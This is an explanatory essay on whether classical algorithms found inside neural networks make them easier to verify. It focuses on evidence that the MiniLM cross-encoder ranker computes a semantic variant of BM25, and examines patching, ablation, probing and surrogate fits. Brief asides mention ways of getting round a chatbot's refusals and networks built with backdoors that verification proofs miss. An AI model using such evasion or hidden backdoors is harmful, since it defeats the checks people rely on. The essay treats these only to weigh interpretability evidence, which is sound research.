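# Do classical algorithms found inside neural networks make the networks easier to verify?

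## What does it mean for a network to contain an algorithm, and to be verified?

A neural network is a program that engineers train instead of writing. They fix its layout, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody chooses the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output, and reading the weights one at a time reveals almost nothing about those steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover them. Researchers in this field occasionally report finding a procedure that people had invented long before the network was trained. They say that the network "contains" or "implements" the procedure, which is then called an embedded algorithm.

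The clearest practical case comes from search. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores how well a document matches a query. A document gets credit for each occurrence of a query word (the term frequency, or TF), gets more credit if few documents contain that word (the inverse document frequency, or IDF), and loses some credit for being long. Many search systems now pass their top results to a neural ranker, a network that scores documents by their relevance to the query. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) analyzed one such ranker and concluded that its components compute a version of BM25 that also gives credit for words of similar meaning. The ranker learned the formula from training on search queries and passages, without anyone programming it in.

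BM25 is a one-line formula, and a person with school algebra can prove things about it. If the ranker computes BM25, the same proofs may cover the ranker too, so that anyone could check software that nobody could check before. How reasonable this hope is depends largely on what people mean by "contains" and "verified", and they use both words loosely.

### The parts of a transformer

The ranker is a transformer, the same broad design that underlies ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table (the embedding matrix) converts each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. This ranker is a cross-encoder, which means it takes the query and the document together, as one sequence with a special marker at the front, and outputs a single score.

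Every token keeps a running vector that the layers revise. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed treating that running vector as a communication channel, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. For layer ℓ the bookkeeping is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

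where *h* is the stream and *h′* is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

The attention part consists of several parallel heads that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes positive weights over the tokens in the sequence, which sum to one, and adds a weighted blend of those tokens' information to that token's vector. For the query word "Quebec", a head might put most of the weight on the places where "Quebec" appears in the document. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the vector at the front marker into the relevance score.

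A transformer's final vector is the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs added, so an investigator can replace or delete one contribution and see how the score changes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that jointly contributes to one behaviour. The BM25 claim is about a circuit made of attention heads and the embedding matrix. Lu and colleagues left the MLPs for later work.

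### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a network contains an algorithm may mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a network contains an algorithm if its outputs resemble the algorithm's on a sample of inputs. This can be checked without examining the network's internals, but it is weak evidence, because any decent ranker will agree with the ranking algorithm BM25 much of the time. Given a query about Quebec, both will rank a page about Quebec above a page about ice cream, and they could do so for unrelated reasons.

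Decodability is the claim that an investigator can read the algorithm's quantities off the network's internal vectors. Investigators test this by probing. They collect the vectors that the network produces on many inputs, then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict some quantity from them, such as the IDF of a word. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't show how much the information shapes the representation. For example, a probe for grammatical category may really be detecting which word the vector represents. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, adds the long-standing concern that a complex probe can infer features the network never uses.

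*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the correct answer is perfectly decodable from a network's scores but has no influence on its choice. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The score for answer 1 is −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1, so anyone can work out *Z* from it. Both values are below zero, so the network picks answer 0 every time.

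Causal match is a stricter standard, under which changing the internal quantity should change the output as the algorithm predicts. Investigators can make such changes with two methods. In patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, save the internal values from one run, and copy some of them into the other. Lu and colleagues used pairs such as a sentence calling Quebec a small city in Canada and the same sentence with an extra "Quebec" at the end. If copying one head's values from the longer text into the run on the shorter one raises the score, that head carries information about the extra word. A refinement called path patching allows the copied change to reach only one chosen downstream component and keeps everything else at its original values, so investigators can trace what information each component passes to another.

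Ablation instead removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average. Barez and colleagues want two tests. Removing the circuit should break the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is necessary, and removing everything else should leave the behaviour mostly intact, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. They want each result compared with the same test on an equal number of random components.

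An intervention should change the network's score by the amount the algorithm predicts, and the theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. Researchers pair a variable in the algorithm, such as TF, with a location in the network. They then choose a base input and a source input, and run the base input with the variable's value replaced by its value from the source input. They make the same swap at the paired location in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report the share for which the outputs agree, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy and describes as a graded measure. Most published causal matches are therefore matters of degree, measured on a sample of input pairs.

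Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests to explain how much one may conclude from each method. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a given layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new way of getting round refusals. They complain that researchers in the field routinely gather the weaker evidence and make the stronger claim.

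The remaining sense is equality on a domain, which means that the network and the algorithm give the same output for every input in a stated set. A causal match on *every* pair of inputs would imply this, because some pairs use the same input as both base and source, and the transplant then changes nothing. A match on only a sample of pairs does not imply it. Equality has to be proved for a trained network, but it is easy to get when the network is built to have it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), for example, includes a small network with weights handcrafted to implement a given algorithm.

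### A toy ranker that passes three and fails the fourth

Take an invented ranker that handles one query consisting of one word, with a rarity weight of 2. The classical algorithm is: score = 2*n*, where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The network has two neurons,

*a* = *n* and *b* = max(0, *n* − 20),

and its output is 2*a* − 5*b*. The people studying it have a test collection in which no document repeats the word more than 20 times.

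On that collection *b* is always zero, so the network's scores equal the algorithm's exactly, and the resemblance is perfect. A probe recovers *n* from neuron *a* without error. Patching also works, since copying *a* from a document with seven occurrences into the run on a document with three raises the score from 6 to 14, as the algorithm predicts. Ablating *a* sends every score to zero, while ablating *b* has no effect. An investigator could reasonably report the lack of effect from *b* as evidence that the circuit is complete.

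Now suppose documents can contain up to 100 occurrences of the word. A document with 20 scores 40, but one with 21 scores 42 − 5 = 37, and each further occurrence lowers the score by 3. At 34 occurrences, the algorithm predicts 68, but the actual score is −2, lower than that of a page that never mentions the word. Pages stuffed with keywords are not unusual inputs for a search engine.

The experiments were sound. The network equals the algorithm on documents with at most 20 occurrences, which takes one line to prove because *b* is zero there, but the claim is false for the domain "at most 100". The difference between the network and the algorithm, −5*b*, is the unexplained remainder. It is zero on every document tested but reaches 400 points in size on some untested documents.

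### Testing, interpretation, verification, auditing

The toy case helps distinguish four activities that people often confuse. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the desired ones. A single failure shows that something is wrong, but even a thousand passes show only that the network is right on the inputs tested. Interpretation means explaining how the network gets its outputs. A faithful explanation is one that closely matches what the network computes. It gives reason to expect certain behaviour on new inputs, and it helps testers choose which inputs to try. For example, anyone who had read off the formula for *b* would have tried a document with 21 occurrences. But even a faithful explanation remains a hypothesis supported by evidence.

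Verifying a network means proving that it meets an exact requirement on every input in a domain, or proving a bound on how often it does. This doesn't require understanding how the network works. If the domain is small enough, running the network on every input and checking the outputs is a proof. Auditing is broader and less precise. Someone accountable for the decision judges whether a system is fit for a stated use, drawing on tests, interpretations, proofs and any other available evidence. An auditor also has to ask whether the proved requirement was worth having. For example, if a ranker provably never lowers a page's score for containing one more keyword, spammers can add keywords without risking a lower rank score.

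A verification result consists of a specification, a domain, a network and a proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form as "for all *x*, *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*))", where *P* defines the domain, *f* is the network and *Q* is the condition its output must satisfy. The field's oldest benchmark is a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which takes five measurements and gives one of five pieces of advice. One of its specifications is roughly that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, the network never advises that the way is clear.

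Even specifying what a ranker should do is hard, because nobody has an exact definition of "relevant". Retrieval researchers have partial rules, which they call axioms. For example, a document with more occurrences of the query words should rank higher, other things being equal. One could prove or refute that a given ranker follows this rule.

The domain, the set of inputs the proof covers, is also hard to specify. Ideally it would include every input the system will meet, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set mostly has no precise mathematical description, so people use small regions around the training examples instead. A proof about the network in exact real-number arithmetic can also fail for the running program, which uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have built networks with backdoors that such a proof cannot detect.

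The proof itself also takes a lot of computation. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word documents, far too many to run through the network. Other methods reason about many inputs at once, but each neuron that can be on or off may split the argument into two cases. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computation in the worst case. Showing that no violation exists is much harder than confirming one, which only requires running the network once.

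For a document of fixed length, the classical formula BM25 gives a word a credit that is essentially a rarity weight times *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of times the word occurs and *k* is a positive constant. That fraction equals 1 − *k*/(*n* + *k*), which rises with *n*, so one more occurrence never lowers the score as long as the rarity weight isn't negative. This short proof covers every word, every count and every document of that length. People designed the formula from a few parts with known behaviour, and the proof can follow those parts. A network's millions of trained weights have no such parts, or at least none that anyone can see beforehand.

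### Does recognising the algorithm help?

Some researchers expect that finding a classical algorithm inside a network makes the network easier to verify. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a person who knows which steps a network carries out can handle whole families of inputs together. On very small transformers, they obtained compact proofs, which take far less computation than running every input. The guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves out.

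The other camp fears that a familiar algorithm will draw attention away from that leftover part. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the whole field, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a causal experiment can produce it. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing further on. The model's behavior doesn't change. But an investigator searching the internal values for a "gender" direction may find one that blends the idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping values along that blend turns "is" into "are" when the man becomes a woman, so the model appears to choose verbs by gender. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching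 an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, because Gross and colleagues do not treat a recognised algorithm as a proof, and Sutter and colleagues do not call recognition useless. The open question is how much work it takes to bound the effect of the part of the network that the algorithm leaves unexplained, and whether that is less work than verifying the network directly without the algorithm. In the toy ranker, the unexplained part is one neuron, and bounding its effect takes a line of arithmetic. In the ranker that Lu and colleagues studied, the unexplained part includes every MLP layer and most of the attention heads, and they offer no bound on its effect.

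## How does a neural ranker compute something like BM25?

BM25 scores a document *d* for a query *q* by adding up one contribution for each query word *t*:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,n_t}{n_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *n*ₜ is the word's term frequency, |*d*| is the document's length and *L* is the average length in the collection. Engineers choose the constants *k*₁ and *b* by experiment, because theory does not fix them. Common values are 1.2 for *k*₁ and 0.75 for *b*.

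In a document of average length the bracket equals 1, and with *k*₁ = 1.2 the fraction becomes 2.2*n*/(*n* + 1.2). One occurrence of the word gives a factor of 1, two give 1.375, and ten give about 1.96. The factor never reaches 2.2, so a page that repeats a word a hundred times gains little over a page that repeats it ten times. Search engineers call this saturation. If the document is twice the average length, the bracket rises to 1.75 and one occurrence gives a factor of only 0.71.

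The other ingredient is the rarity weight. In a collection of *N* documents, of which df contain the word, the classic version is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\ln\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}$$

Suppose a collection has a million documents, "Wellesley" occurs in 1,000 of them and "college" in 100,000. The weights are then 6.91 and 2.20. For the query "Wellesley college", an average-length page with one occurrence of each word scores 9.10. A page that contains "college" but not "Wellesley" cannot score above 2.2 × 2.20 = 4.83, however often "college" occurs.

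### Axioms that a ranker can pass or fail

Researchers can't look for this formula in a network all at once, so they break it into axioms, partial rules that they can test one at a time. *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) lists six axioms. Four of them matter here, along with a fifth, STMC1, which Fang and Zhai added two years later to cover words of similar meaning.

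| Axiom | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | One-word query, two documents of equal length | The document with more occurrences of the word scores higher |
| TFC2 | One-word query, three documents of equal length with *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 occurrences (*n* at least 1) | The first extra occurrence adds more to the score than the second |
| TDC | Two query words, two documents of equal length with the same total number of occurrences | The document with more of the rarer word scores at least as high |
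| LNC1 | Two documents that differ by one extra word that is not in the query | The document with the extra word does not score higher |
| STMC1 | Two documents that differ in how close their words are in meaning to the query word | The document with the closer words scores higher |

Fang and colleagues checked BM25 itself and two other classical formulas, and none of the three met all six original axioms unconditionally. BM25's problem is its rarity weight, which turns negative for a word that occurs in more than half of the documents. If a word occurs in 600,000 of a million documents, its weight is −0.41, and every further occurrence of the word in a document lowers that document's score. Using a rarity weight that stays positive fixes every violation except that of TDC.

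The failure on TDC is partly due to a flaw in the axiom. If one average-length page contains "Wellesley" ten times and "college" not at all, and another contains each word five times, TDC requires the first page to score at least as high as the second for the query "Wellesley college". Under BM25, the first page scores 13.6 and the second 16.2, because of saturation, meaning that each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. Most searchers would probably prefer the second page.

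So a ranker could follow the axioms without computing BM25, which can itself break one of them. Fang and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary for a reasonable formula but not sufficient for a good one. In studies of neural rankers, the axioms are mainly useful because an experimenter can use each one to choose two documents to compare.

### Earlier evidence

Researchers suspected for some years that neural rankers had learned the components of BM25. Most of these rankers descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Choi and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT's parameters, particularly its embeddings, contain IDF information. Chowdhury and colleagues probed larger language models adapted for ranking and could recover how many of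 the query's words a document covered, but not its BM25 score. These results are evidence that the information can be decoded from the models, but not that the models use it to rank documents.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used patching instead of probing to study TAS-B, a small ranker with six layers of twelve heads. TAS-B is a bi-encoder, meaning that it turns the query and the document into vectors separately and then compares the two. For one test query, "average snowfall nyc", they took a sentence giving New York's average snowfall and made two copies, one with an extra "snowfall" at the end and the other with the filler word "a" there. The filler keeps the two documents the same length, as TFC1 requires. They then copied internal values from the model's run on the "snowfall"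 copy into its run on the filler copy.

Copying in the values from four of the 72 heads made the padded document score at least as high as the one with the extra "snowfall". In the two earliest of these heads, the added word attended mainly to its other occurrences in the document, as one would expect if these heads count repetitions. The other two behaved differently, and Chen and colleagues guessed that they combine the counts into a broader relevance signal.

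The result had limits. The four heads mattered a lot for documents that were already relevant but hardly at all for the least relevant ones, and when the experimenters removed query words instead of adding them, they found no important heads. When they put the extra word at the start of the document, the signal moved to that word, whereas BM25 does not depend on word position. Ordinary patching also measures a head's total effect on the score, including its effect through later components, so Chen and colleagues recommended path patching as a remedy.

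*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software tool for patching rankers and tested it on a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, using 1,000 texts from two standard test collections. Adding query words produced a consistent response in several of the cross-encoder's heads, but only a diffuse one in the bi-encoder. The bi-encoder result is somewhat at odds with the four clear heads in TAS-B. One possible reason is that, in the TAS-B study, Chen and colleagues used only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when they altered the documents.

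### Tracing the score backwards

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) applied path patching to the cross-encoder ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2 in *Pathway to Relevance*, the conference version of the study introduced earlier. This freely available ranker has twelve layers of twelve heads and about 33 million parameters. It was trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries and passages.

They started from 10,000 query-document pairs that Chen and colleagues had built, and altered the documents to suit each axiom. For TFC1, they appended a query word, such as another "Quebec". For STMC1, they had GPT-4o propose twenty related words and appended the one whose embedding was closest to the query word's, which for "Quebec" was "Toronto". For TFC2, they had GPT-4o write five sentences that each began with a pronoun, then replaced the pronouns with the query word one sentence at a time to make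 a series of documents. For LNC1, they added up to five sentences from documents on other topics. They made no pairs for TDC and studied rarity another way.

Path patching takes four runs. Call the original document the baseline and the altered one the perturbed document.

1. Run the network on the baseline and save every internal value.
2. Run it on the perturbed document and save those values too.
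3. Run the baseline again, with one component (the sender) set to its value from the perturbed run. Hold everything else at its baseline value except one later component (the receiver), and record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver set to that recorded value, and see how far the score moves.

If the baseline scores 2, the perturbed document scores 5 and the fourth run scores 3, then the direct route from sender to receiver accounts for a third of the difference. Lu and colleagues took the final score as their first receiver and asked which heads feed it. They then used those heads as the receivers for the next round, and so on back towards the input.

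The first round, on 2,000 random pairs, identified four heads in the eleventh layer, labelled 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 because layers and heads are numbered from zero. Lu and colleagues call them relevance scoring heads. Patching each one raised the score by more than 30 percent, and the same four had the largest effects whether the added word was an exact match or only a related one. Across all heads, the effects for exact and related matches correlated at 0.99, although exact matches changed the score more.

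At these heads, the front marker draws on the words of the *query*, so information about matches has already moved from the document into the query words by this stage. The four heads also appear to divide the query words by rarity. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues reported correlations between each head's attention and the IDF of the query words of 0.88 for head 10.1, about 0.8 for 10.4 and 10.7, and 0.21 for 10.10. They describe head 10.10 as favouring common words. Its weak positive correlation doesn't fit that description well, though the words it attends to are on average more common than those the other three heads attend to. They hypothesised that the ranker gives more weight to the output of heads that handle rare words, so that each word's match is multiplied by something like its IDF.

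The next round used the four scoring heads as receivers and found two groups of heads that feed them. Heads 8.10 and 9.11 are the query contextualisation heads. In both, all the query words attend mostly to the one or two rarest words in the query, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. This spreads a rare word's match signal over its neighbours.

The second group contains thirteen matching heads, spread from the first layer to the ninth, which compare the query with the document. In a matching head, a word attends strongly to copies of itself and more weakly to words with related meanings. Lu and colleagues checked this by correlating attention with the similarity of the word vectors, and got 0.50 for the matching heads and 0.13 for the rest. A query word's total attention to the words of the document acts as a "soft" term frequency, in which "Quebec" counts for a lot and "Toronto"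 for a little.

Then they ablated all thirteen heads by replacing their outputs with averages. On the documents with an extra exact match, the average score fell from 5.15 to −4.39. On those with an extra related word, it fell from −2.00 to −4.61. The gap between the two sets shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2, as one would expect if the ranker could no longer detect matches of either kind. The experiment lacks the control that Barez and colleagues ask for, which is the same ablation on thirteen heads picked at random. Without it, some of the fall could be the effect of disabling any thirteen heads in a network of this size.

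Vast and colleagues studied the same ranker with a different method, and their results support the list of heads. They gradually turned a blanked-out input into the real one and credited each component with its share of the change in the output. Eight of the ten most important heads they found are on the list of thirteen.

### Saturation and length

BM25 makes two corrections to raw word counts, and Lu and colleagues also looked for these. One of them, saturation, showed up clearly. In most matching heads, attention to a word jumps with its first occurrence in the document and rises only slightly with each later one.

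The arithmetic of attention makes this unsurprising. A head's weights over all tokens sum to one, so the copies of a word share a fixed total with everything else in the text. Suppose that before the head scales the weights to sum to one, each copy of "Quebec" has weight *w*, and all the other tokens together have weight *S*. Then *n* copies receive

$$\frac{nw}{nw+S}=\frac{n}{n+S/w}$$

of the attention, which is BM25's saturation curve with *S*/*w* in place of *k*₁. If *S*/*w* happens to be 1.2, a second copy multiplies the total by 1.375, exactly as in the formula. Irrelevant text adds to *S* roughly in proportion to its length, and BM25's length correction has that form too. Real heads are messier, since the weights depend on context and differ from copy to copy. Still, part of the resemblance to BM25 may come from the way attention works, with no need for training to have discovered anything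 about search.

The evidence on document length is inconsistent. If the argument above is right, attention to a match should fall as irrelevant sentences are added. The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* reports that it does, but the appendix reports that attention rises for matching and non-matching words alike while the relevance score falls. Lu and colleagues suggest that attention mixes several signals, which later parts of the ranker separate. That may be right, but it still leaves document length as the least secure part of the case for BM25.

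### Rarity in the embedding matrix

A cross-encoder sees one query and one document at a time, so it can't count how many documents contain a word. If it uses IDF, which is calculated from that count, it must have stored the values during training. Path patching had shown that the matching heads take their input almost entirely from the embedding matrix, so Lu and colleagues looked there for the IDF values.

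The embedding matrix has one row for each of the ranker's 30,522 tokens. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple layers, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

$$W_E=\sigma_0u_0v_0^{\top}+\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

In each layer, *v* is a direction in the space of word vectors, *u* holds one number per token measuring how far that token lies along the direction, and σ is the layer's overall size. The first *u*, which Lu and colleagues write as *U*₀, has a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in MS MARCO. The minus sign doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of *u* and *v* together leaves the matrix unchanged. A correlation of this size means that *U*₀ accounts for about half of the variation in IDF, so it is only a rough table of token rarity.

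This evidence is correlational, like the earlier evidence from BERT. To find out whether the ranker uses the list, Lu and colleagues edited it. For the query "computer science department number", they wrote two documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science", then changed the entry for "computer" as if the word had become rarer. Averaged over many queries, the first document's score rose more than the second's, and larger edits raised it further. Making the word more common had the opposite effect, though the trend briefly reversed in places. They also measured attention at head 10.1, the scoring head that follows the rarest words. Raising a word's stored rarity made the front marker attend to it more, so the edit worked at least partly through the predicted route.

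The experiment shows that *U*₀ affects the score, but it is weaker evidence that *U*₀ acts *only* as a rarity weight. The edit changes the vector for "computer" in both the query and the document. Moving both vectors in the same direction may well make them match more strongly, which would raise the first document's score through the matching heads, independently of IDF. Soft term frequency and *U*₀ do look fairly separate, at least in the unedited ranker. Their correlation is only 0.14, and almost no match information reaches the part of the scoring heads that determines which query words to attend to.

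### Fitting a formula to the ranker

At this point Lu and colleagues had a list of parts and a guess about how the parts combine. They tested the guess with a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. For each query word *qᵢ* it uses the stored rarity −*U*₀(*qᵢ*), the matching score MS(*qᵢ*, *d*), which is a weighted sum of the soft term frequencies from the thirteen matching heads, and the product of the two. The surrogate's output is a weighted sum of these quantities over all the words in the query:

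$$\hat{s}(q,d)=c+\sum_i\Big[-a_i\,U_0(q_i)+b_i\,\mathrm{MS}(q_i,d)-c_i\,U_0(q_i)\,\mathrm{MS}(q_i,d)\Big]$$

The product is the part that resembles BM25, since it multiplies a rarity weight by a term-frequency factor.

Lu and colleagues used linear regression to choose the coefficients that brought the surrogate's output closest to the ranker's own scores. They did not fit it to human judgements of relevance, because the aim was to imitate the ranker whether or not it was right. They used only five-token queries, with 80 percent of the data for fitting and the rest for testing.

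The surrogate's scores correlated with the ranker's at 0.82, while BM25's scores, with its constants tuned to *k*₁ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, correlated at 0.42. Squaring these correlations shows that the surrogate accounts for about 67 percent of the variation in the ranker's scores and BM25 for about 18 percent. Later fits on twelve other collections gave similar correlations.

The surrogate clearly captures a good part of what the ranker does, but the comparison with BM25 overstates how well it does. BM25 has two adjustable constants, which apply to every word of every query, whereas the surrogate has separate coefficients for each position in the query. If each of the thirteen heads also has its own weight, both alone and in the product, that makes up to 27 coefficients per query word, or 135 for a five-word query. Lu and colleagues limited query length because the number of coefficients grows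 so fast with each added word.

With that many coefficients, a regression can fit patterns that have little to do with BM25. For example, the ranker might tend to give higher scores to queries that begin with "what". BM25 has no constant that could express this, but the surrogate has a coefficient for the rarity of the first word. Because "what" is very common, that coefficient would capture part of the pattern and raise the correlation.

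The same example shows a second advantage, which comes from the term −*aᵢU*₀(*qᵢ*). This term depends only on the query, so it can't affect which document ranks first. But it can shift all the scores for one query up or down together, which improves the correlation when the data contain many queries. BM25 was never meant to produce scores that are comparable between queries.

Testing on held-out data guards against coefficients that memorise individual pairs, but it doesn't remove either advantage. The test also may not be very strict, because the original 10,000 pairs came from 100 queries with 100 documents each. A random split would put the same queries on both sides, and Lu and colleagues do not report splitting the data by query. Chen and colleagues had also selected those queries because they produced unusually large responses to changes in term frequency. A fairer comparison would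 have used a regression with equally many coefficients on ordinary word counts and IDF values, or on the attention of thirteen heads from outside the circuit.

The surrogate's inputs also differ from BM25's. Anyone can compute BM25 from a document and a table of word frequencies, but getting the surrogate's matching scores requires running the ranker's first nine layers and reading off the attention. The surrogate applies a simple formula to quantities that only the network can supply, and the 0.82 measures how well those quantities predict the score. The tests of soft matching, saturation and length provide separate evidence on whether the quantities themselves behave like BM25's.

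### Editing out offensive words

If the account is right, people should be able to use it to steer the ranker. Lu and colleagues tried this on a practical problem. Inserting an obscene word in a harmless document sometimes raises its relevance score. They inserted single words from a public list of offensive terms in their test documents and collected 17,537 cases in which the score rose significantly. Then they edited *U*₀ to make the offensive word count for less.

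After the edit, the document with the offensive word ranked below the clean version in 80.4 percent of cases. The edit did little damage elsewhere. Lu and colleagues measured this with nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. With a large edit, nDCG was 0.986, which they describe as a drop of 1.39 percent.

This is decent evidence of control. Changing one number per word, in a place the analysis had identified in advance, moved the ranking in the intended direction four times out of five. It is weaker evidence for BM25 in particular. The large edit multiplied the word's entry by −1,200, which must make its vector unlike any in the ranker's training, and a random change of that size might also have stopped the word from helping a page rank. The paper reports no such comparison. About 3,400 cases also stayed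 uncorrected, so a search company that wanted to keep offensive pages out of its results would do better to filter them by the same word list.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues adapted the ranker to a collection of nutrition articles, and in one version they first edited *U*₀ to match how rare each word is in that collection. That version gave the best results for the top-ranked document, but they ran the experiment with only three random seeds and call the findings preliminary.

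### Where the ranker departs from BM25

BM25 scores each query word independently. For the query "Where is Wellesley", the score for "where" depends on how often "where" occurs in the document, and "Wellesley" has no influence on it. In the ranker, the scores are not independent, because heads 8.10 and 9.11 add part of the match for "Wellesley" to the vector for "where" before the scoring heads read that vector.

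Lu and colleagues illustrate their account with this query and the sentence "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts". They give "where" and "is" rarity weights of 0.06 and 0.02, and "Wellesley" a weight of 0.69. One matching head gives "Wellesley" a score of 1.3, with 1 for the exact match and 0.3 for related words such as "college". If we count all three matching heads in the illustration and set every fitted weight to 1, "Wellesley" supplies about 95 percent of the total. "Where" and "is" would contribute next to nothing in BM25, but in the ranker they also help carry the signal for "Wellesley".

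Vast and colleagues found the same route with their own methods. Information about relevance collects in the query words and reaches the front marker only in the last few layers. The surrogate leaves out this exchange. It has no term that combines the features of two different query words, and it includes neither the contextualisation heads nor the scoring heads. Adjusting the regression's coefficients can make up for some of this, and the rest stays unexplained.

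The other large difference from BM25 is soft matching, which gives a page credit for words related to the query. For the query "Quebec", BM25 gives a page about Toronto no credit, while the ranker gives it some. This often helps, because people describe the same thing in different words, but here it raises the score of a page the searcher doesn't want.

BM25 may also not be the formula the ranker computes. Lu and colleagues chose it because it is well known and earlier studies had pointed to it, and they acknowledge that the ranker may implement other formulas built on the same heuristics. One candidate is plain TF-IDF, which multiplies term frequency by rarity without BM25's saturation curve. The surrogate can't distinguish between the two, because its central term is a match multiplied by a rarity weight, a form that TF-IDF shares. BM25 differs from TF-IDF in how it handles repetition and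 length, but the ranker's attention provides clear evidence only for the handling of repetition.

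## Does the BM25 account hold up, and does it hold for other rankers?

So far, the evidence for the BM25 account comes from a single ranker, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2 (MiniLM), which Lu and colleagues name as their first limitation. They also suggest three reasons why their surrogate doesn't reproduce the ranker's scores more closely. A linear regression can't match a nonlinear network everywhere. The circuit may be missing the MLP layers or attention heads that other test documents would have revealed. The ranker may also use general knowledge it learned before it was trained to rank.

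The BM25 account omits the MLP layers, which hold about 14 million of MiniLM's 33 million parameters, roughly twice as many as the attention heads. Patching showed that they contribute little to the input of the matching heads, so they probably don't do much of the matching. It is still unclear what they do to the match signal between those heads and the final score.

### Twelve more collections

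The surrogate's first test used five-token queries from MS MARCO. Lu and colleagues then tried twelve other collections, on subjects from finance to medicine. They took the ten documents BM25 ranked highest for each query, grouped the query-document pairs by query length, and fitted a separate regression for each length on 80 percent of the pairs.

They judged the results partly by nDCG@10, which scores the first ten places of a ranking:

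$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *gᵢ* is the relevance grade that human judges gave the document in place *i*, and *Z* is the sum for the best possible order. If only one document is relevant, the ranking scores 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third and 0.29 when tenth.

| | Median correlation with the ranker's scores | Median rank correlation with the ranker's order | Mean nDCG@10 |
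|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| The ranker | – | – | 0.510 |
| Surrogate | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.451 |
| Regression on random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

The first two columns favour the surrogate. The regression on random numbers fails completely, so having many coefficients can't produce these correlations by itself. The surrogate also follows the ranker's order within a list much better than BM25 does. Shifting all of a query's scores together would leave that order unchanged, so the surrogate's advantage can't come only from such shifts. The lists are short, though, and the rank correlation varies a lot between them, with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

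Lu and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation to unseen datasets, which overstates it. They fitted new coefficients on the twelve collections, so the test shows that the *form* of the formula carries over. It doesn't show that coefficients from MS MARCO would predict the ranker's scores on medical articles. (The appendix also counts 22 regressions but only 19 query lengths with enough data.)

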